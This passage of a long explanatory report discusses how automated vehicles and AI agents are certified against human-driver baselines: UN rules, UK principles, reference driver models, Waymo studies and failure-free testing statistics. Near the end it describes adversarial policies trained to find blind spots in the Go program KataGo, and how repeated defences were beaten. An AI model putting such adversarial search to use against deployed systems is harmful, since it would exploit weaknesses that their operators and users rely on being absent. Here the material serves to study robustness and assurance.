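Manufacturers must also have a safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system, and auditors check it. They must show that their test environments, including simulations, are credible. After release, they must monitor and report on how the cars perform, and each car must record safety-relevant data. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the centre of the draft is the safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.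 The authority that reviews the safety case may demand demonstrations, audits or more tests.

Matching the human driver is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because a system must also be free of unreasonable risk. The human standard also works only weakly as a pass mark. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. His remarks appear in a session report on *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks UN vehicle rules. A paper the United Kingdom submitted on 30 September identifies requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific provision for assessing them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary.

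The forum has not yet adopted its separate guidance on how a manufacturer should show that its system matches this driver. In September its working party on automated vehicles forwarded a revised draft for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a July proposal on the competent and careful driver. Under the proposal, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, and take account of national differences. They may use a reference driver, a set of behaviours, or a combination, and no approach is presumed to be better than another. If they use data on a population of drivers, they should select, process and interpret it appropriately.

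Under this proposal each manufacturer chooses its own human baseline, and the approval authority decides whether it is good enough. Two manufacturers could measure their systems against different drivers and both comply. Because countries recognise one another's approvals, a lenient authority could in effect lower the standard for the rest. According to Collision Repair Mag, William Wallace of Consumer Reports, commenting on a draft regulation that used the same phrase, wrote that the comparison needs "clear, objective and measurable safety criteria". He is right that the phrase alone settles little, but the formula regulators have already tried for motorway driving had serious faults too.

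### Britain's safety principles

The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that "careful and competent" is already Britain's legal benchmark for safe human driving. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 extends it to automated vehicles as a minimum, and the draft principles go no higher than "equivalent". The government opened the consultation on the draft a week before the UN vote and closed it on 9 September. The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) expects the final statement to go before Parliament next year.

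Before their 2022 report, the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, consulted on whether an automated car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an at-fault crash, or safer overall than the average driver. All respondents wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed on how much safer. When a later consultation proposed the competent and careful driver standard, 56% were in favour and 39% against. Some respondents to the most recent call for evidence thought this standard unambitious for machines that never get tired. The government replies in *Automated vehicles* that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that going beyond the UN rules would delay the cars and any safety benefits they bring.

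The government also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to show statistically whether a system meets such a target, and police collision data are unreliable in some regions. Collision figures also arrive too late, because the minister has to decide on authorisation before the cars are in wide use. These are good reasons not to set a number at authorisation, but they are weaker for the annual fleet review that the Act also requires, because the cars will have a collision record by then.

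The draft describes behaviour through ten principles, which include anticipating hazards, obeying traffic law, keeping control of the vehicle and staying within the system's design limits. Britain's driving-test and vehicle approval agencies have adapted the driving examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar method for motorway systems, but it defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. That standard is far more demanding than an ordinary licence, which shows how widely interpretations of "careful and competent" can vary.

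In the government's judgement, if each vehicle behaves as a careful and competent driver would, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will become safer. An examiner can see whether a car slows for a hazard, but not whether the software has a fault that causes one severe crash in ten million miles.

Two of the principles concern human baselines. The tenth requires any comparison with human drivers to use data from comparable places and circumstances. The data must also represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow the traffic rules. Waymo's main crash benchmark, which covers all drivers in a few American cities, would meet neither requirement. Under the sixth, automated vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This is looser than the European ethics report's rule that no group should face more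 harm than before, since it seems to permit a proportionate increase.

### One cut-in, step by step

An older UN rule, Regulation 157, covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways. It requires them to minimise risk at least as well as a competent and careful driver could, and an annex describes two reference driver models to help define that standard. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) explains how the models work and tests them. They cover three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes. If a model avoids a crash in simulation, the crash counts as preventable, and the automated system should avoid it too.

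Model 1 follows fixed rules when another car cuts in. It does not react while that car stays within 0.375 m of the centre of its own lane. Once the car leaves this zone, the model allows 0.4 seconds for perceiving the risk and another 0.75 seconds before braking can begin. It then brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, is below 2 seconds. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to a hard 7.6 m/s².

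In an invented example, the model drives at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). In the next lane, a car 30 metres ahead is travelling at 20 metres per second and starts to move over at 1 metre per second. The lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the cars 1.8 metres.

| Time (seconds) | Sideways movement (m) | Gap (m) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.0 | The other car starts to move over |
| 0.38 | 0.38 | 26.3 | It leaves the zone, and the model starts to perceive a cut-in |
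| 0.78 | 0.78 | 22.3 | The model has perceived the risk, and the braking delay begins |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 21.5 | The other car reaches the lane line |
| 1.53 | 1.53 | 14.8 | The delay ends with 1.5 seconds to collision, so the model brakes |
| 2.13 | 2.13 | 9.2 | Braking reaches full strength |
| 3.14 | 3.14 | 5.3 | Both cars are at the same speed, and the gap stops shrinking |

The model avoids this crash with 5.3 metres to spare, so if an automated system crashed here, the crash would count as preventable. If the other car had started less than 24.7 metres ahead, the model would have hit it, and the crash would have counted as unpreventable. If the other car had started 50 metres ahead, the time to collision would have been about 3.5 seconds when the delay ended. The model would then have held its speed until the gap had shrunk to 20 metres, although a careful person would presumably have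 eased off sooner.

The delay is the same however sharply the other car moves. If that car moves sideways at speed $v$, then by the time the model is ready to brake it has moved

$$d = 0.375 + 1.15\,v$$

metres. At half a metre per second, it is only 10 centimetres over the line. At 2 metres per second, the whole car is already in the model's lane.

Model 2 has no fixed delay of this kind. It predicts the paths of both cars and scores the danger on two scales from 0 to 1. The first scale detects driving that is not defensive enough, and the second detects an imminent crash. While the second score is zero, braking is proportional to the first:

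$$b = 4P \ \text{m/s}^2$$

Here $P$ is the score on the first scale, so a score of 0.25 produces gentle braking of 1 m/s². Once the second score rises above zero, braking can reach 6 m/s². This method is called fuzzy logic because it grades danger instead of applying cut-offs as model 1 does.

Model 2 brakes less hard than model 1, but this has little effect on its performance. In the example, braking at 6 instead of 7.6 m/s² uses an extra 1.2 metres of the gap, while starting to brake half a second later uses an extra 5 metres. A reference driver's performance therefore depends mostly on when it starts to brake.

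### Thirty-eight near-crashes

Before this study, the only published test of the two models had used everyday traffic filmed by drones over German motorways. Olleja and colleagues compared the models with human drivers in emergencies. They searched SHRP2, the American camera study that was the source of Goodall's crash rates for attentive drivers, for cut-ins that had forced a driver to act suddenly.

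A search of the database gave 685 events, of which three were crashes and the rest near-crashes. An earlier master's thesis had reviewed the first 209 near-crashes with complete data and kept 51. It had dropped events in slow traffic or on curves, events that did not look dangerous on video, and those in which the driver steered instead of braking, because the models can only brake. It had also dropped events in which distraction played a part. Olleja and colleagues removed another 11 because of poor or obstructed video and two because they could not tell when the driver began to brake, which left 38.

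For each event, they reconstructed the other car's path from the front camera, marking its position by hand and using radar to correct the distances where they could. They then removed the driver's braking, kept the driver's car at a constant speed, and had each model brake when its rules required. The other car followed its original path whatever the model did. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash, so only those 24 can be used to test whether a model prevents one.

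| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Braked later than the person | 27 | at most 10 |
| Braked earlier than the person | at most 7 | 28 |
| Median difference from the person | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

*The "at most" figures are the remaining events, which could include ties.*

Of the 24 events that required a reaction, Model 1 crashed in three (13%) that real drivers had survived. With so few events, the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 32%. In all three crashes, the other car was moving sideways quickly, which is when a fixed delay is most harmful. In four other events, Model 1 did not brake at all but did not crash.

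Model 2, by contrast, sometimes braked too early. It braked more than 2 seconds before the human driver in five events, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. In the drone study, too, it had often braked for cars that never crossed the lane line. Some anticipation is normal, though, as the human drivers began to brake while the other car was still entirely in its own lane in 63% of the events. The figure was 71% for model 2 and 35% for model 1.

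The 38 events were all near-crashes, so by definition the people in them had avoided crashing every time, and model 1 could only do as well or worse. However, people crashed in only 3 of the 685 events in the original search. Their crash rate in events like these 38 would be somewhat higher, because the later selection kept the more dangerous events, but it is unlikely to approach 3 in 38.

Olleja and colleagues conclude that these drivers were probably average or slightly worse, though their skill is harder to judge. Two-thirds were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed American drivers, and younger drivers tend to be slower to detect hazards. SHRP2 mostly found its near-crashes by looking for sudden manoeuvres such as harsh braking. This excluded drivers who saw the cut-in coming and slowed gently, and those who missed it completely and avoided a crash by luck. Leaving out distracted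 drivers made the sample safer, but distraction had contributed to only 6.3% of the 685 events.

If so, a model of a competent and careful driver should brake earlier than they did. That makes model 1's lateness a more serious fault than the figures suggest, and model 2's 0.7 seconds a less serious one, since a careful driver may achieve some of it. How much is unknown, because the study included no group of drivers known to be careful. It also covers only cut-ins, so it does not test the models in the other two situations.

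### How a bad model changes the verdict

A reference driver model separates the crashes an automated system must prevent from those it is allowed to have. In the invented cut-in, suppose model 2 brakes first, as hard as it can. A person brakes 0.7 seconds later, and model 1 brakes half a second after the person, as hard as the person does. The gaps and speeds are otherwise the same.

| Driver | Starts to brake after | Smallest starting gap without a crash |
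|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.53 seconds | 24.7 m |
| Person | 1.03 seconds | 19.7 m |
| Model 2 | 0.33 seconds | 13.9 m |

An automated system that needs a starting gap of 22 metres would pass against model 1, even though it would crash in some cut-ins that the person avoids. Those crashes count as unpreventable under model 1. A system that needs only 17 metres is better than the person, but it would fail against model 2 because it crashes at gaps between 13.9 and 17 metres, where the person would crash too.

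In the example, model 2 starts to brake when the other car has drifted only 33 centimetres, which is within the range that model 1 treats as normal wandering. Olleja and colleagues describe a case in which this makes the standard impossible for people to meet. A car drifts slightly towards the next lane, and a second or two later its driver decides to swerve across. Model 2 avoids the crash because it has already slowed down in response to the drift. A competent person would have ignored the drift, since such drifts are usually harmless, and might not have stopped in time.

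A regulator might still reasonably prefer the stricter model and accept that some good systems will fail. But the standard would no longer be a human one, and a manufacturer could fairly object if the law had promised one. The policy might also make the cars worse, because the easiest way to pass against model 2 is to brake as readily as it does. A car that brakes for every small drift is unpleasant to ride in and may surprise the driver behind.

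Olleja and colleagues go further and suggest that an automated system should generally brake neither later nor earlier than the benchmark. The limit on late braking is sensible, but the limit on early braking would penalise a system for noticing danger before a person could, and earlier detection is one of the main reasons to want automated cars. Counting how often a system brakes for no good reason would address the worry about early braking more directly.

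The two models only provide guidance under Regulation 157, so their faults do not automatically lead to a wrong approval. The faults matter beyond that regulation because the draft guidance for Regulation 185 would let manufacturers supply their own reference drivers. Reviewers will need to check those drivers against real emergencies, which had not been done for these two models when they entered Regulation 157.

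### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo calls its reference driver NIEON, short for non-impaired with eyes on the conflict. Unlike model 1, it has no fixed reaction time. Olleja and colleagues describe it as based on surprise. The modeled driver expects, for example, that the car in the next lane will stay there, and responds once events have contradicted that expectation strongly enough to change it.

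A small calculation with invented numbers shows the principle. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the neighbouring car is about to change lanes, so the odds are 1 to 99. Each tenth of a second of sideways movement is twice as likely if the car is changing lanes as if it is only wandering. After $n$ tenths of a second the odds are

$$\frac{2^n}{99}$$

and a lane change becomes the more likely explanation after seven tenths. If the car moves so sharply that each tenth of a second is four times as likely under a lane change, four tenths are enough. The driver then needs more time to move a foot to the brake. Sudden events therefore produce faster responses, which is the urgency that model 1 lacks.

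The result also depends on what the driver expected beforehand. If the driver already puts the chance of a cut-in at 1 in 10, perhaps because the neighbouring lane is about to end, recognising the gentle drift takes 0.4 seconds instead of 0.7. At the closing speed in the cut-in example, the gap shrinks by 3 metres in those 0.3 seconds. The model's builder has to decide what a careful driver would expect, and assuming a less watchful driver makes the baseline easier to beat.

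Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used NIEON in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), a technical paper for a congress of automotive engineers in Detroit. All four are Waymo researchers, so the company made the system, the reference driver and the comparison. They reconstructed in simulation fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operates. They then put Waymo's software, and separately NIEON, in place of the driver who had to respond to somebody else's dangerous move.

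| Result in 16 conflicts | Waymo | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

NIEON did not prevent six of the crashes, but it made five of those less severe. The remaining risk of serious injury was 7% of the original with Waymo's software and 16% with NIEON. The paper also reports that Waymo's software did better than NIEON in every simulated event. Where both prevented the crash, "better" can only mean "no worse", so Waymo's software was ahead only in the six conflicts where NIEON crashed. If each were equally likely to do better in any of those six, Waymo's software would do better in all of them one time in 64.

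This is reasonable evidence that the software responds well to the kinds of emergency in the sample, but it comes from only 16 conflicts in one Arizona suburb. Scanlon and colleagues also used only events in which somebody had died, whereas Olleja and colleagues' SHRP2 study used only events that people had survived. Fatal crashes probably include many in which the responding driver was slow, impaired or looking elsewhere, and an attentive model will do well in those. The 84% is therefore weak evidence of how much safer NIEON is than ordinary drivers in ordinary conflicts.

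Scanlon and colleagues say that no human driver is both always attentive and consistent in performance. NIEON is meant to be better than the average driver, and the British consultation says that such a model may resemble a careful and competent driver "under some definitions". Neither point shows that NIEON brakes when attentive people actually do. Olleja and colleagues recommend considering the surprise-based approach for future benchmarks, but they did not run NIEON on their 38 near-crashes. Doing so would take little work and provide a useful outside check.

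### What happens before the conflict

Scanlon and colleagues distinguish between avoiding a conflict and avoiding a collision once the conflict has begun. Their study measures only the second. In the sum of harms from the first section, each type of situation contributes roughly

$$R = c \times p \times s$$

where $c$ is the number of conflicts per mile, $p$ the chance that a conflict ends in a crash, and $s$ the average harm in a crash. A reference driver that takes over when the conflict starts can only be used to compare $p$ and $s$. A system that is half as likely as the model to crash in a conflict, but gets into three times as many, would have 50% more crashes and still win the comparison.

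Much of careful driving is keeping $c$ low and arriving at a conflict slowly enough to deal with it. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van, 12 metres in front of a car. All the drivers below brake at 7.6 m/s², and for simplicity we assume their brakes reach full strength immediately.

| Driver | Speed on approach | Time before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated system | 25 mph | 0.5 seconds | Hits the child at 12 mph |
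| Attentive reference driver | 25 mph | 1 second | Hits the child at 24 mph |
| Person who slowed for the van | 15 mph | 1 second | Stops 2.3 m short |

The automated system easily beats the reference driver, because it reacts in half the time and hits the child at half the speed. But the reference driver starts at the speed the automated system had chosen. A careful person who had seen that the van could hide a child would have been driving more slowly and would have stopped, even with reactions no faster than the reference driver's. The same issue arises with the Santa Monica crash, in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school.

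Other evidence can cover what happens before the conflict. Crash rates per mile include the effect of $c$, because a driver who avoids a conflict also avoids the crash that could follow. Under the British draft, a car should predict hazards as well as respond to them, and an examiner can watch whether it slows beside a parked van. A simulation could also start the human model ten seconds earlier and let it choose its speed, but somebody would then have to decide how fast a careful driver passes a parked van near a school, which can't be determined from reaction-time data.

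## What passing tests shows about situations nobody has listed

Crash records, benchmark tasks and simulated conflicts show how an AI agent performed in situations it happened to meet or that somebody designed. Whoever certifies the agent also has to judge how it will perform in all other situations. Probability theory limits how much a long run of tests without a failure can show about those.

### A test without failures

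Suppose an agent has the same probability $p$ of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent, so one result does not affect the next. It then gets through $n$ trials without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

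The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, rounded up from 2.996. If the hospital discharge agent completes 90 discharges without a serious medication error, its true error rate could still be as high as one in 30. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 discharges without an error.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), engineers typically want conventional computer systems whose failure could be catastrophic to fail less than once in a billion demands. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to work. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion demands without a failure, so Bloomfield and Rushby think testing is not enough for anything beyond everyday risks.

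Road deaths are rare enough to cause the same difficulty. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* gives 39,254 deaths for that year, or 1.19 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower, a driverless fleet would need

$$n = \frac{3}{1.19 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 252 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. One death raises the requirement to about 400 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 530 million. Waymo's fleet has driven 271 million miles, but it had already been in two fatal crashes by 127 million, so it cannot use the figure for a clean record.

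Kalra and Paddock of RAND made this calculation well known in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used the 2013 death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The required distance also depends on how much confidence the tester wants. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for vehicle components, it would fall to 64 million miles, and at 99% it would rise to 422 million.

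The requirement also depends on the year, because the human benchmark is a "moving target", as Kalra and Paddock put it. The 1994 and 2013 rates below are from Kalra and Paddock, the 2023 and 2024 rates are from NHTSA, and the 2025 rate is as reported by Smart Cities Dive.

| Year | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1.73 | 173 million |
| 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million |
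| 2023 | 1.26 | 238 million |
| 2024 | 1.19 | 252 million |
| 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million |

A fleet that completed 252 million miles without a death at the end of 2025 would have met the 2024 standard but not the 2025 standard.

### Showing an improvement over human drivers

A fleet that is only slightly safer than people would probably fail this test, because somebody would die before it finished. If its death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would have only a 9% chance of completing the distance without a death. The tester therefore has to allow for some deaths and drive far enough to tell the two rates apart. Kalra and Paddock use the formula

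$$n = \lambda_a \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta}}{\lambda_h - \lambda_a}\right)^2$$

Here $\lambda_h$ is the human death rate and $\lambda_a$ is the fleet's true rate. The two $z$ values are 1.645 for 95% confidence and 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. The formula squares the difference between the rates, so halving the improvement roughly quadruples the distance.

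| What the fleet has to show | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate below the human rate, with no deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Death rate 20% lower, with a 50% chance of detecting it | 5 billion | 225 years |
| Death rate 20% lower, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 518 years |
| Death rate 5% lower, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 215 billion | nearly 10,000 years |
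| Reported injuries 20% lower, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 161 million | 7.3 years |

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet (which later became Waymo) had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles. They concluded that a fleet of 100 cars could not practically demonstrate a reduction in deaths of anywhere from 5% to 90%. Fleets have since grown, so this conclusion now holds only for small and moderate improvements. By an exact calculation, a fleet with a death rate 80% below the human rate would need about 580 million miles to demonstrate it, a little over twice what Waymo has driven. But no company can drive that far before release, so such distances cannot serve as an acceptance criterion.

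One response is to count crashes, which are more common than deaths. The safety engineer Peter Bishop (2016) suggested this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a mailing-list post about the RAND report. About a million miles without a crash would then be enough, and 100 cars could drive that far in a year. He argued that seat belts and airbags stop most crashes from killing anyone, and that driverless cars will have them too. This works only if the new system's crashes are about as severe as people's. An agent that almost never scrapes a bumper but occasionally fails to see a lorry across the road would do very well on a count of crashes.

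A researcher whose team revisited the RAND calculation gives another response in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to the same mailing list, which is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. Developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, so the useful question is how much safe driving adds to the confidence they already had.

Suppose a fleet has either half the human death rate or three times it. It would complete 100 million miles without a death 55% of the time in the first case and 3% in the second, so a clean record favours the safer rate by about 20 to 1. A ministry that was 50% confident in the safer rate beforehand should now be 95% confident, although the fleet has driven far less than 252 million miles. A ministry that started at 10% should be only 69% confident. The post similarly concludes that confidence after safe operation depends heavily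 on confidence beforehand, and that strong claims remain hard to prove.

### Moved and updated agents

All these figures assume a constant failure rate, conditions like those of the test, and an agent that stays the same.

A change of place can break the second assumption without anybody noticing. Suppose a situation comes up once every 10 million miles in the city where a fleet was tested, and the software handles it so badly that somebody dies in one encounter out of 100. Over 252 million miles, the fleet would meet it about 25 times, with a 78% chance that nobody dies. If the company then moves to a city where the situation comes up once every 100,000 miles, this situation alone would cause 10 deaths per 100 million miles, more than eight times the human rate. The original test would still be a sound measure of the risk in the first city's mix of situations.

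An update replaces the agent that passed the test. If a company released new software every month and wanted 252 million clean miles for each version, it would need about 14,000 cars driving day and night. Companies avoid this by carrying evidence over from earlier versions. Favarò and colleagues write that a readiness review at Waymo also uses data from previously approved configurations that "remain behaviorally relevant". That is reasonable for a small change, but somebody has to judge which old miles still count, and the $3/n$ formula can't be used to decide that.

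The assumption of a constant failure rate is also doubtful, because the cars share software and sometimes share conditions, such as a power cut that turns off every traffic light in a district. Tests of office agents can have a similar problem. If a hospital generates 3,000 simulated patients from ten templates, the agent may handle all the variants of a template alike, in which case the evidence is closer to ten trials than to 3,000.

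### How often something new turns up

Nobody can list the situations that are missing from a test, but it is possible to estimate how often they will occur. The usual method is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Sort the observations into types and count the types that appear exactly once. If there are $N_1$ of them among $n$ observations, the chance that the next observation belongs to a type not yet seen is about

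$$P_{\text{new}} \approx \frac{N_1}{n}$$

To see why, suppose we remove one observation from the pile at random. Its type will be missing from the rest only if that type appeared exactly once, which happens with probability $N_1/n$. The next observation from the road should be of a new type about as often.

Say a company has recorded a million miles and classified each by the most unusual thing that happened in it. If 2,000 types appear exactly once, about 0.2% of future miles, or one in 500, will contain a type not yet recorded. A fleet that drives 100,000 miles a day would meet about 200 new situations a day at first.

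The estimate depends on how situations are divided into types. The figures below are invented, and all are for the same million miles.

| How the analyst divides situations | Types seen once | Estimated share of new miles |
|---|---|---|
| Broad headings, such as "cyclist crosses the road" | 20 | 0.002% |
| The division in the example | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| The same, also divided by weather, light and road layout | 150,000 | 15% |
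| Every mile is its own type | 1,000,000 | 100% |

Two situations belong in the same type only if the agent handles them alike. An engineer could try to work out from a conventional program's code which situations it handles alike. Nobody knows this in advance for a neural network, so analysts will tend to draw the boundaries between types where a person would.

A low estimate of how often new situations occur is reassuring about total harm. Suppose an agent does 40% less harm than people in familiar situations, and 0.2% of its miles involve new ones. Under the sum of harms from the first section, it would still pass unless its average harm in those miles were more than about 200 times the human average. This is a good reason not to reject a human pass bar just because some situations are unlisted. The estimate is less reassuring when one new situation can affect a whole fleet at once, or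 when the agent moves somewhere with different situations, because it assumes that future observations come from the same source as past ones.

A new situation also has no human baseline. The overall human crash rate includes crashes in which people met something strange, but nobody can separate these from the rest. American drivers cover about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so they would meet a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles about 330,000 times a year. Police reports would record only the encounters that ended in a crash, and probably not under a heading that an analyst could search for. Researchers could stage the situation in a driving simulator and measure how people cope, but only after somebody had thought of it. A reference driver model could produce a baseline for any situation, but its builders checked it against familiar conflicts, if at all.

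### Why a short driving test is enough for people

People can get a driving licence by passing a test that lasts less than an hour. If a candidate drives ten miles without a serious mistake, the calculation for a clean record shows only that she makes serious mistakes in fewer than about 26% of miles. Licensing authorities accept this, although it is weak statistical evidence that she is safe. Someone who thinks a fixed set of tests should be enough for an AI agent could therefore ask why machines should face a higher standard.

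Authorities rely on much more than the test when they license a driver. Examiners check abilities in which candidates differ, such as using the mirrors or judging a gap in traffic, and leave out those that practically everybody has. No examiner checks whether a candidate can tell a child from a picture of a child on the side of a bus, or whether she will slow down when she can't understand what is happening ahead. She has these abilities because she is a person who has spent at least sixteen years around other people. Authorities also have the record of millions of earlier drivers who passed similar tests.

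An AI agent that passes the same test has shown the abilities the test covers, but nobody can assume it has the others. This is a problem for the British agencies that have adapted the driving examiners' framework for automated vehicles, because a framework built to find differences between people may not test for an ability that every human candidate has had.

The comparison makes people look somewhat better than they are. New drivers crash more than experienced ones, and many places restrict them for their first months, so even for people, passing a driving test does not establish that someone is a safe driver. People also share weaknesses, such as looking straight at a motorcycle and failing to notice it. Those weaknesses are at least familiar, and crash statistics already include the crashes they cause.

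AI agents could also build a record of their own. If one company's releases repeatedly passed a set of tests and then performed on the road as predicted, the tests would become better evidence for the next release from the same line. Favarò and colleagues describe checking whether performance during each rollout matches the predictions on which the approval was based. Over time, such checks could provide the kind of evidence for Waymo's tests that decades of licensed drivers have provided for the driving test. That evidence would not apply to a different company with a different design, and it would be weaker after a major redesign.

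Engineers can also trust a bridge without a long list of tests, because they understand how steel and concrete carry a load and can reason about loads they never applied. Bloomfield and Rushby want assurance of critical software to rest on a similar, near-complete understanding of how the system works and what could go wrong. They consider this infeasible for machine learning at present, because developers arrive at a system's behaviour by experiment and cannot see in detail how it comes about. Assurance of an AI agent therefore cannot rely on either a shared human nature or a full understanding of the design.

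### Go programs that lose to weak players

Still, an agent good enough to beat the best people might have picked up the abilities of ordinary people along the way. The board game Go is a test of this idea. Go programs began to beat top professionals in the middle of the last decade, and one of them, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, later beat ELF OpenGo.

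Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in the Go program KataGo. They trained an adversary program by having it play a frozen copy of KataGo many times. The adversary could check how KataGo's network would respond to a position but had no access to the network's inner workings.

Their first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. After the researchers added a simple rule to block this, that adversary lost all 1,000 of its games. They then trained another, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo playing at a setting much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 36 of 50 games.

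The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by steering it into a kind of position, involving a large ring of stones, that KataGo evaluates incorrectly. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before losing the stones. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and used the strategy without computer help to win over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo account on a public server.

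Other Go programs had the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and people using the strategy by hand have beaten several other leading programs. By the rule for clean records, ELF OpenGo's 20 straight wins had shown a loss rate below about 14% against opponents like those professionals, but they gave no evidence about opponents who play in ways no professional would.

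Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness before a deliberate search found it.

### Attempts to repair the programs

KataGo's developer soon added examples of the problem positions to its training. This stopped the original adversary almost completely, but after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against the repaired program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was to use later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more of the problem positions. The second was to put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a weakness and the program learned to counter it. The third was to train a new program that used a vision transformer, a different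 type of neural network. The table gives the results for newly trained adversaries, with one figure from FAR.AI's summary of the work, *Beyond the Board*.

| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Extra training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra training, December 2023 version | 65,536 | 27% |
| Extra training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
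| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

*Different adversaries produced these results, so the rows are not a measured trend.*

Another adversary found a new weakness, unrelated to rings of stones, and won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version when that version examined 512 positions per move.

The defences had some success, and countering a known attack took relatively little computing. Over the nine rounds, the attacking side used 18 times as much as the defending side. One new adversary beat the resulting program in 81% of games at 512 positions per move, but in only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against enough different attacks might eventually protect a program fully. According to the July 2025 version of the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, variants of the original attack still beat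 all three defences. The newest KataGo version in these tests dates from May 2024, and current versions may be harder to beat.

The nine rounds also show that a human list of situations can be misleading. Each new adversary used a slightly different arrangement of stones. Tseng and colleagues report that people find the differences subtle and can defend against one arrangement about as easily as another. The program learned to handle each arrangement after losing to it, then lost to the next. A human analyst would probably have counted these positions as a single type, marked it as fixed after the first repair, and made a Good–Turing estimate that was far too low.

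These results don't show how often KataGo would fail in ordinary games, where such positions rarely arise. Wang and colleagues also say that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training by self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that play as it does. Systems that learn from human data may not share the problem. But Go has fixed rules, few possible moves and programs far better than any person, so it should be one of the easier settings in which to make a program robust.

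One clear counterexample is enough to answer the argument from the driving test. KataGo would meet almost any human standard based on results against strong players, yet it lacked an ability that an amateur can learn from a short explanation. How much this matters for another agent depends on who it deals with. Other drivers have little reason to spend months searching for a manoeuvre that confuses a robotaxi. But an agent that approves refunds or insurance claims will deal with people who gain from finding its weak spot, and once one of them finds it, a situation missing from the tests can become common.

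### Guards and limits

One way to deal with unlisted situations is to limit what the agent can do in any of them. Restricting the operational domain makes new situations less frequent, but Bloomfield and Rushby rely more on guards, simpler components that check the AI's output while it runs. A guard on the discharge agent could block any dose above a fixed maximum, even if nobody had foreseen the chain of events that led the agent to propose it.

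Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards work less well for cars. To stop a car from hitting something, a guard has to perceive it, which usually requires machine learning too, so the guard may miss the same things as the system it is guarding. They suggest using several different methods of perception and dividing the operational domain into very small parts. They also warn that many disasters come from unexpected interactions between components that each work as specified. A hospital that tested its medication, insurance and instruction agents separately could miss such a failure.

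### Waymo's twelve criteria as a worked case

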